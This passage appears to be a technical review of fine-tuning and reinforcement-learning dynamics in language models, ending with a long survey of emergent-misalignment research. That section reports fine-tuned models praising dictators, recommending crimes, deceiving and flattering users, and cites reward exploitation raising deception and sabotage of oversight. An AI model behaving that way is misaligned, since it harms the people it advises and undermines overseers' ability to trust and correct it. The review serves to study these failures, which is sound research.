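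Rofin and colleagues explain this with measurements along individual training steps. The change in representations grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but each further increase in step size reduced the loss by a smaller additional amount. For example, if a step of size s changes the representations by s and lowers the loss by s − s²/2, then eight steps of 0.2 and three steps of 0.8 both lower the loss by 1.44 in total. The changes in the representations add up to 1.6 for the small steps and 2.4 for the large ones.

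The length of pretraining also matters. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. The base model kept improving between 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the later checkpoint scored up to 3% worse than the earlier one at following instructions and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and it didn't appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

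To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added noise to the weights in proportion to the spread of the initial weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more in models pretrained for longer, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. With enough noise, the growing damage outweighed the gains from extra pretraining. This agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable. However, Chen and colleagues saw the floor of their GPT-2 model's basin widen during pretraining, and suggest that overtraining could make models more robust.

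Rofin and colleagues argue that the fall in the learning rate late in pretraining is an important part of the cause. Their argument depends on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. If the loss along a direction is ½λx², one step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. When λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lets training settle in places ten times as sharp, where later fine-tuning steps have larger effects. Language model training uses Adam and random batches of text, so the exact threshold may not apply.

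Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness from how much random noise changed a model's predictions. In SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant during pretraining and rose quickly once developers lowered it. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate may not be the whole cause, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found that those with more pretraining were more sensitive.

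Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the schedule directly by pretraining models with and without a final fall in the learning rate. They then tried a range of fine-tuning rates for each model. The table compares the constant rate with the best of the falling schedules on each measure:

| Model size | Pretraining validation loss | Score before SFT | Score after SFT |
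|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The models trained with a constant learning rate were worse before SFT and better after it. Yano and colleagues also found these models in flatter regions of the loss landscape, which the researchers think made the models easier to adapt. This is stronger evidence that the schedule affects fine-tuning than the SmolLM3 result is, because Yano and colleagues set the schedules themselves. But the gain for the smaller model is slight, and the scores after SFT combine what a model learned with what it retained. The constant-rate models may have done better because they learned more from SFT, even if they forgot just as much.

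## Sudden gains during reinforcement learning

The tests so far compare finished models, so they show little about how training got from one to the other. During reinforcement learning, a model can fail at a task for hundreds of steps and then master it quickly. Such a jump is the most natural place to look for a move into a new basin.

The strongest example comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They wanted tasks that couldn't have been in the starting model's pretraining data, so they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Solutions to the original puzzles existed only as images on old websites. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new families of puzzles. In one family, called HAS, the factory has to accept robots whose tape contains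 a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts at each. If that result covers all 100 test problems, the model failed 12,800 times, so its average success rate is below about 0.02%.

### Getting through the plateau

Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on HAS. GRPO, the algorithm they used, scores each answer against the other answers to the same problem:

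advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every answer in a group fails, the rewards are all equal and the group gives the model nothing to learn from.

Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases each program passed. This reward soon levelled off, with almost no programs passing every case, but the training gave the model a better starting point for the strict reward, which is 1 for a program that passes every case and 0 otherwise. After the switch, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

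The model was still receiving some reward during the plateau. Each step used 48 problems with 16 answers each, or 768 answers. Even at a full-pass rate of 0.1%, that gives about three successes every four steps, which the model can learn from even though they are too few to see on a chart. When Sun and colleagues put recent successful answers back into training, the jump came earlier. This suggests that the timing of the jump depends on how often the model trains on a success.

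The term "grokking" applies loosely here. It usually refers to a late jump in performance on new examples, as in the networks of Lin and Wang, but here performance jumps on the training problems themselves.

### Which runs jumped and what transferred

The same 4-billion-parameter model also improved suddenly on a second Manufactoria family, REGEX, and on BouncingSim, a set of tasks that require writing programs to simulate balls in moving containers. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model improved suddenly on HAS. The pattern therefore appears in more than one model and task, but the 4-billion-parameter model could already solve some REGEX and BouncingSim problems before training.

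On a harder family, PREPEND, partial credit rose a little but the full-pass rate stayed at zero. The REGEX run reached a high score, then collapsed when training continued. Practice on some related puzzles could replace partial credit. Training on REGEX prepared the model for HAS, since both involve matching patterns, but training on a family of similar difficulty about comparing numbers didn't.

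Sun and colleagues tested transfer on BouncingSim. After training on six basic kinds of simulation, where the full-pass rate had jumped to about 70% near step 200, the model scored as follows:

| Test problems | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as training | 70–85% |
| Easy extension | 50–75% |
| Medium extension | 15–50% |
| Hard extension | below 10% |
| New combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
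| Qualitatively new motion | near 0% |

The model had scored near zero on the combinations before training, so it had learned more than a set of memorised answers. But these results concern a skill the starting model partly had, so they don't show how far the new skill on HAS would transfer.

### How a smooth change can produce a jump

Suppose a solution needs 50 correct steps, each with the same independent chance of being right. If that chance rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance of a correct solution rises from 0.5% to 7.7%. A further rise to 0.99 brings it to 60.5%. Under a strict pass-or-fail reward, the average reward would barely change during the first improvement and then jump during the second, even though each step became only slightly more reliable both times.

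Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea on invented algebraic systems. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on problems that combined two to five. A model's success rate on whole problems correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate operations, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. With five operations, raising each success rate from 30% to 70% raises the product from 0.2% to 16.8%. At the lower rate, a model would usually fail all of a few dozen attempts and seem to lack the ability.

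The independence assumption is a simplification, because a reasoning model may notice and correct a mistake, and a single misunderstanding can cause errors in many steps at once.

Reinforcement learning also speeds up as the model succeeds more often, because successes supply the reward. In the simplest case, basic policy-gradient training changes only one number, the log-odds of success, at a speed proportional to p(1−p), where p is the success rate. Moving from 0.1% to 10% then takes about 38 times as long as moving from 10% to 90%, although the log-odds changes by almost the same amount in both (4.7 and 4.4). The success rate therefore seems to plateau for a long time and then jump, even though there is no ridge or boundary to cross.

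*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for training on a mixture of short and long problems. When the gap in difficulty is large, success on the longer problems stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly. Meanwhile, training on the shorter problems keeps improving features that the longer ones need.

Not every apparent jump is real, either. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a fixed set of 1,024 problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was right. In one set of runs, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went the other way. Chance could produce many of these changes, because a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 47% chance of being solved at least once in 64 attempts.

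On problems the model would later solve, its failed answers were more uncertain near the beginning than those on problems that stayed unsolved. This could be a sign of progress before the first success, or the problems it later solved may just have been slightly easier for it all along.

### Weights that move in straight lines

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that the weights mostly don't change direction in ordinary RLVR runs. One might expect them to if a jump marked a sharp turn in training. The researchers saved checkpoints and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. They measured the fit with R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for, which is 1 for a perfectly steady drift.

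They did the same for outputs. They had the starting model write solutions to competition problems, then measured the log-probability that each later checkpoint gave to every token in those fixed texts. These are the median R² values for some of their runs, with the share of weights above 0.7:

| Run | Weights | Weights above 0.7 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.845 | 79.4% | 0.831 |
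| RLVR, learning rate 0.00001 | 0.835 | 76.2% | 0.783 |
| RLVR, plain gradient descent | 0.810 | 73.4% | 0.768 |
| SFT | 0.426 | 25.9% | 0.344 |

More than 70% of weights passed 0.7 in all twelve RLVR runs, which covered models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This held for both mathematics and instruction-following data.

Random walks often look like trends. A weight that moved at random, with no consistent direction, would have an R² of about 0.44 on average, so an R² of 0.7 is weaker evidence of a trend than it seems. The SFT figure is close to the random baseline, but the RLVR figures are well above it, so those weights do seem to drift in a consistent direction.

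The "70% of weights" figure also excludes weights that stayed constant. The main run uses checkpoints from DeepScaleR, in which 53.8% of stored weights ended at their starting values. If most of those never changed during training, the weights with a good linear fit make up little more than a third of the model.

The comparison with SFT is further weakened because the SFT run used a different model, different data and a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the usual RLVR rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that a tenfold increase in learning rate doesn't remove the linearity in RLVR, but that result may not hold for a thousandfold increase.

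They attribute the linearity to noise in the reward. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it penalizes correct steps in a failed solution as much as the mistake, and only frequent patterns remain after averaging over many answers. To test this, they added noise to SFT by randomly reversing the training signal on some tokens. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582, then fell when they added more noise. Noise seems to contribute, but in this test it accounted for less than half the gap between SFT and RLVR.

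### Predicting later models

The linear drift is regular enough to predict later models. Wang, Liu and colleagues took two checkpoints from a run and extended the line between them, much as ExPO does with an SFT model and the preference-trained model built from it. When they extrapolated from the checkpoints at the start and step 300, accuracy on competition problems peaked at about step 900 and then fell.

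They also alternated 20 real training steps with an extrapolation equivalent to 100 more. This reached 38% accuracy after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100. The direction that training finds early evidently remains useful over a long distance, at least on these benchmarks. The eventual decline could come from errors in the estimated direction, as they suggest, or from moving out of the region where the model works well.

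Their theorem explains why the direction might stay fixed. Let v be the average gradient of the log-probability of successful answers under the starting model. If the model stays close to its starting weights, the GRPO update is approximately

√(p / (1−p)) · v

where p is the success rate. The proof assumes "lazy training", meaning that the gradient of each answer's log-probability hardly changes as the weights move. That is already a way of saying that the model stays near its start. The theorem therefore can't serve as evidence that it does, and they acknowledge that the assumption may fail in very long runs.

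The formula also suggests that in a run with a sudden jump, the weights would tend to move slowly during the plateau and faster as successes became common, even if their direction never changed. The factor in front of v is about 0.03 at a success rate of 0.1%, but ranges only from 0.5 to 2 between 20% and 80%, though Adam would even out some of the resulting difference in speed. Because the speed changes, a straight line fitted to the weights against training steps would fit badly, even though their path through weight space was straight. None of the runs used a task designed to be unsolvable at the start, so the results don't show what happens in a case like HAS. The weights did stop moving linearly near entropy collapse, when a model's outputs lose nearly all their variety.

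Wang, Liu and colleagues go too far when they read the linear drift as support for the view that RLVR mainly brings out what the base model can already do. In the 50-step example, a steady improvement in one direction raises the chance of success from 0.5% to 60.5%. Their token measurements also follow solutions that the starting model wrote, so they would miss a method that model never used.

### What pass@k can settle

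Researchers usually argue about new abilities in terms of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@128 is 72%. A test's score is the average over its problems.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR doesn't extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Their RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models matched or overtook them with many. To see how this can happen, suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each 10% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it to zero on the second. The average chance of solving a problem then rises from 10% to 45% with one attempt,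 but falls from 99.9% to 50% with 64 attempts.

In their ProRL paper, also from 2025, Liu and colleagues replied that training had been too short. After prolonged reinforcement learning, their models solved some problems that the base model failed to solve even with extensive sampling, including puzzles built from letter shapes. Among the five compared earlier, these runs also left the fewest stored weights unchanged.

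Pass@k alone can't settle the dispute. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, so an ability that seems absent may only be rare. With a large k, lucky guesses can also look like ability in the base model. Answers on the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

### Results from controlled settings

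Chess gives researchers more control, because they can choose all the training data and check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before moving, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding only completely correct solutions.

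Reinforcement learning steadily raised pass@1, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in all but the smallest model tested, and sometimes fell slightly. On its own, that would support Yue and colleagues. The changes in the probabilities of individual moves were more mixed. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These gains and losses can cancel out in pass@16.

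Shen and colleagues describe the moves below 5% as nearly absent, but a move with a 4% probability has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. Raising such a move into the top three changes the model's preferences substantially, but the model already made that move sometimes.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe present a stronger case for new methods in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small model on the single steps of an invented system for rewriting strings of letters. The model then had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems step by step. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 16 problems per level in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts.

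The trained model had learned to combine steps. If "ae" shortens to "c", and "bc" shortens to "a", then "bae" can shorten to "a" in one move. These combined moves were rare at first, began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so the model could have earned it with invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every move and found that the model increasingly used valid ones. SFT on the model's own successful answers improved faster at first but levelled off and produced many more invalid moves.

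They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits, after an SFT stage that taught only single steps. The test problems were too long to solve step by step and came in four levels of 40 each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, while the SFT model rarely solved any, even in 1,024. The model trained with reinforcement learning also applied a simplification that training had neither demonstrated nor required, in 7 of the 9 circuits where they tested for it.

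The token limit creates much of the difficulty, though. With longer answers, the starting models might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. Reinforcement learning added a shorter method, built from steps the model already knew. For practical purposes this is still a new ability, but it depended on pretraining. Models that had seldom seen several shortening steps in a row during pretraining never reliably learned to combine them.

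*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its artificial environment, the outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new action. Training strengthened existing habits when this number was below a threshold, but above it the model learned the new action and generalised it. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. On this account, neither side is right about reinforcement learning in general, and Sun and colleagues' partial credit worked because it moved the model across the threshold.

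### A new ability doesn't need a new basin

Resolving the dispute over whether training only selects among existing abilities or adds new ones would not establish whether the model has left its pretrained basin. Training could add abilities while the model stays in that basin, or move the model out of it while only selecting among abilities it already had.

Selecting existing abilities may take only a small change to the weights, so it is plausible that the model stays in its basin. But outputs don't determine weights, and a heavy SFT stage can move the weights a long way while mostly changing which abilities the model uses. New abilities can also appear within a single basin. In the 50-step example, a slight improvement in an existing skill is enough to make a hard problem solvable. The combined moves that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed also grew out of existing skills, and they need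 not raise the loss on pretraining text.

A new basin doesn't imply a new ability either. The barriers between Juneja and colleagues' BERT classifiers separated different strategies for the same task.

To measure a barrier across a jump, one would take a checkpoint from the plateau and another from after the rise in the same run, then compute the loss on pretraining text along the line between them. Using the task reward instead would be misleading, because the ramp-based formula can produce a barrier even when improvement is smooth. Suppose a task requires 50 steps to all succeed, and the reliability of each step rises evenly from 0.90 to 0.99 along the line. At the midpoint, the success rate is 5.9%, while the ramp between the two ends is at 30.5%. The largest gap along the line is about 27 percentage points, which the formula reports as a barrier even though the success rate rises the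 whole way.

No one seems to have published a measurement of this kind for a language model, though the literature is growing so fast that one would be easy to miss. Sun and colleagues reported reward curves and test scores but not weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues tracked the weights, but in runs without a comparable jump.

The closest barrier measurements are Lin and Wang's, on small grokking networks. They took a normal run and a disturbed one, each at the moment it first reached 95% accuracy on new examples, and tested 51 points on the line between them. Both networks had already made the jump by then, so the line doesn't cross it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies sudden policy changes in reinforcement learning outside language models. There, training usually passed through the same sequence of policies, but with some settings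 it sometimes skipped one.

The training settings limit how far the weights could have moved on HAS. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 with one update per step. If the optimizer was Adam, a weight would typically move by no more than about 0.00005 in 100 steps and 0.0005 in 1,000. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B kept its mathematics score under random noise of 0.0015 per weight, three times the 1,000-step figure. This doesn't rule out a barrier, because Qwen2.5-7B is a different model and training can do far more damage than noise over the same distance. But the model trained on HAS probably moved only a very short distance through weight space as it went from solving almost none of the problems to solving nearly all of them.

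## Broad changes of character after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mentions. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" for any case where fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model harmful more broadly.

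The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever is answering. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce it, and it largely disappeared when the prompts requested the same flawed code for a security course. The measured rate also depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

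Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result but found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models that became misaligned had usually learned to write insecure code first. At the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically detectable, they had on average 93% of the coding skill, though a smaller effect could already have been present.

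### Harmful advice and a single direction

Insecure code is poorly suited to studying smaller models. Fine-tuning on it made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B give misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time, and it didn't misalign the ordinary chat version at all. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and about 99% of their answers were coherent. All nine models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, showed the effect with every dataset, though it was weaker in the Gemma models.

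Ordinary fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model produced up to 36% misaligned answers, so the effect doesn't depend on low-rank training. It also appeared when a single rank-one LoRA adapter was trained in one of the model's 48 layers, which produced 9.5% misaligned answers with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data.

The same group later trained an even simpler change, a single vector added to one layer's activations. The vector has 5,120 numbers, while the model has about 14 billion weights. As with the constant vectors that Gröger and colleagues trained, the frozen weights must perform the rest of the computation.

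A change in one direction can therefore alter a model's behavior across many topics. The change may be large, since Turner and colleagues had to raise both the learning rate and the adapter's scaling factor to get this result. But the number of directions in an update, or of parameters it modifies, is evidently a poor guide to how much of the model's character has changed.

### Whether the change is sudden

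Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp transition during rank-one training, in which the adapter's direction turned as the model became misaligned. They looked for the turn by comparing the adapter's vector v at step t with the same vector five steps earlier and five steps later:

cos( v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t) )

The result is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and +1 if it reverses. Random jitter also gives values near 0, so the calculation has to exclude tiny movements. A slow turn barely moves the result from −1. If the vector turned steadily through 90 degrees over 100 steps, consecutive five-step stretches would differ in direction by only 4.5 degrees, and the cosine would stay at about −0.997.

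The measure of behaviour is coarser. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. This kind of cutoff can make a smooth change look sudden, as pass-or-fail rewards can in reinforcement learning.

Scaling up the adapter's effect before testing can sharpen the transition further. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise steadily from −4 to 0 over 100 training steps. The misalignment rate then takes 55 steps to climb from 10% to 50%. If the researchers tripled the adapter's effect at every checkpoint, the same climb would take 18 steps, even though training had not changed.

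The transition may also come from the form of the adapter. Soligo and colleagues saw no transition when they trained the single vector, though it still produced broad misalignment. They suspect that the transition appears with LoRA because the adapter has to learn several components at once.

Nadaf avoided the cutoff by measuring the gap in log-probability between a misaligned answer and an aligned one. In fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the first training step predicted which questions would shift most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The correlation was about the same at step 20 as at step 375. However, most of it reflects how easily each question's answers shift under any training. The first step on harmless chat data pushed towards misaligned answers more strongly than the first step on insecure code.

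### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice becomes misaligned in general, when it could fit the data by becoming harmful only in medicine. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

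Adding good advice on other subjects didn't produce a model that gave bad medical advice without being broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment still appeared when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. It disappeared at a twelfth, but that model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + λ · KL on other subjects

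The second term is the KL divergence between the original chat model and the model in training, and λ sets its weight. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a narrow solution exists.

Soligo and colleagues then compared narrow and general solutions for the single vector, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter. To compare efficiency, they scaled each solution up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their best loss, and even then the general solutions had a lower loss.

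For stability, they mixed each trained solution x with a random direction y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

At ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y, which has the same length as x if y also has that length. The loss of the narrow solutions rose faster as ε increased in all three forms.

The general solution also had about twice the KL divergence from the chat model as the narrow one, on both medical and general questions, even though its best norm was smaller. Weight distance is therefore not a reliable measure of how deeply a model's behaviour has changed.

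One of the researchers conjectured that the difference in loss arises because a narrow model has to recognise medical questions before it gives bad advice, and occasional failures to do so greatly increase the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a general model always gives the training answer's next token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. A narrow model might give it 0.6 on 95% of tokens but only 0.005 on the other 5%, where it fails to recognise the subject. Its average loss would be 0.75 nats, although it is usually the better predictor. A reader objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so such failures should be rare.

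Conditional misalignment is not always hard to learn, either. In Saxena (2026), *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, most of the misalignment appeared on prompts with a particular formatting cue, even though training used no harmless examples or KL penalty. Mixing in good data can also hide misalignment without removing it. Models trained this way in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) seemed aligned on standard questions but not when the system prompt was about coding.

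### Whether the two solutions share a basin

When Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty from a narrow solution and continued training, the solution became general. The narrow solution therefore wasn't in its own basin on the medical loss alone, since ordinary training could leave it and reach a lower loss. Adding the penalty to a general solution eventually made it narrow, so which solution is stable depends on whether the loss includes the penalty.

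A reader of the work asked whether a path of low loss joins the two solutions or a barrier separates them. Measurements of such a path are hard to find. The reversion shows that training can move a model from one solution to the other, but training may follow a curved path, and its noisy steps can carry a model over a small barrier. Testing the straight line between the solutions would require measuring the loss at points along it, ideally on pretraining text as well as medical data. The fine-tuned models remain almost perfectly coherent, so their loss on ordinary text has probably not risen dramatically, but coherence is a much weaker test than loss.

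In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative minima by varying the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The differences in alignment became small as they added test questions. They can't tell whether their runs ended in one minimum or in several that all produce broad misalignment.

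Nadaf measured how a behavioural loss changed along the directions in which misaligned models had moved. These directions were steeper than average, so a model could not drift along them with almost no rise in loss. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as it does around an ordinary minimum. Its total curvature was 6.9 times that along a matched set of random directions, so a move about 38% as long raises the loss by the same amount. The measurement covers only one model.

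### Misaligning and realigning the same model

If emergent misalignment reflects a lasting change, a model's earlier training should affect how it responds to later training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the sequence in the opposite order.

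Fine-tuning on risky advice quickly misaligned the model, 40 safe examples largely reversed the effect, and a second round of risky advice then failed to misalign it again. At first, it seemed that a small amount of safe data had made the model immune to the risky advice.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. They also report that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. The original misalignment, which they reproduced, isn't shown to be an artefact by this, but conclusions about how permanent or reversible it is are less reliable when the two sets of answers differ in style.

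They also failed to reproduce the link between the adapter's rotation and its behaviour. The rotation measure spiked around step 200 without a matching change in misalignment, and in later rounds it had many peaks whether the model was improving or getting worse. But the comparison is flawed, because the rotation comes from a run with one rank-one adapter, while the misalignment curve they cite comes from a run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Unless they cited the wrong curve, we shouldn't expect the two to line up.

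The original control for intent is also fragile in smaller models. In Nadaf's runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the version presented as educational did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The log-probability measure still differed between the two groups at the first step, but only by about 7%.

### How broad the change is

One critic of Turner and colleagues argued that the insecure-code and advice results are both less broad than they sound. On the pre-registered questions, he noted, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time, only slightly more often than a version trained to comply with harmful requests (5.2%). The advice datasets produced higher rates, but they are much more similar to the test, where a person asks an open question in English and gets advice. On this view, misalignment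 spreads easily between kinds of advice but only with difficulty from code to advice.

Turner and colleagues replied that they define a domain by its subject, so going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to advising a woman to murder her husband is a large step, even if both are advice. They had also checked whether answers simply repeated the training topic, and 90% of the misaligned answers after extreme-sports training weren't about sport. As a clearer example of a jump between kinds of task, they cited OpenAI's finding that training a model to exploit flaws in its reward also increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

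In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the training data but kept its content. For instance, they turned bad medical advice into the output of a small computer program. Models trained on the code versions were less misaligned in every comparison, by 52.5% on average. So the format contributes a good deal to the effect, but much of the effect remains when the format changes.

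Li and colleagues also predicted where misalignment would appear. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure exaggerates how well they can predict single prompts, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from each model's best layer.

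Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested breadth more directly with a benchmark of eight behaviours, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test questions from the training domain. For each behaviour, they measured the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

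Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

These are the averages over all 13 datasets for six of the models:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
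| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The large numbers for deception can mislead because models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning. If Gemma-4-31B started at 60%, for example, its shift of 0.425 would be a rise of 17 percentage points. Some of Ministral's shift may come from its loss of ability. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided the change because its architecture prevented the adapters from modifying much of the network. Each combination also had only one training run.

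Scores on the usual eight questions predicted the overall size of the shift well, with a correlation of 0.84, but not which behaviours changed. Two fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, four times the gap that resampling the questions would produce. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the eight questions across the models, but it raised discrimination by 0.18, which suggests that the standard questions can miss part of the change. The zero score agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein, who found no consistent effect in models below 200 billion parameters.

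### Existing parts in new combinations

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment by saying that fine-tuning selects a character the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains many reckless, deceitful and malicious speakers, and a model has to represent them to predict what they say. Fine-tuning would then only need to make the model more likely to answer as one of them.

The fact that such a small change is enough strongly supports this reading. A vector of 5,120 numbers can't contain instructions for being harmful across hundreds of subjects, so that knowledge must already be in the model. Nadaf adds causal evidence. He ran the chat model on identical answers, presented once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and took the main differences in its internal activity. Removing these differences throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment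 from 27.7% of answers to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised it to as much as 45.4%.

Neither result shows that pretraining alone created the structure, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been post-trained. Removing the structure also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, so it may be needed for giving any bad advice.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this broad misalignment in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found that misalignment training strengthens internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakens those related to being an assistant. Fine-tuning on human-written documents associated with these features didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. The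 material may come from pretraining, but changing the assistant's behavior seems to require training in the assistant's format.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers the cleanest control over pretraining, though in an artificial setting. It varied how much misaligned data small models saw during pretraining. For tasks that were harder to learn, misalignment spread to other domains only when the models had already seen such data in pretraining.

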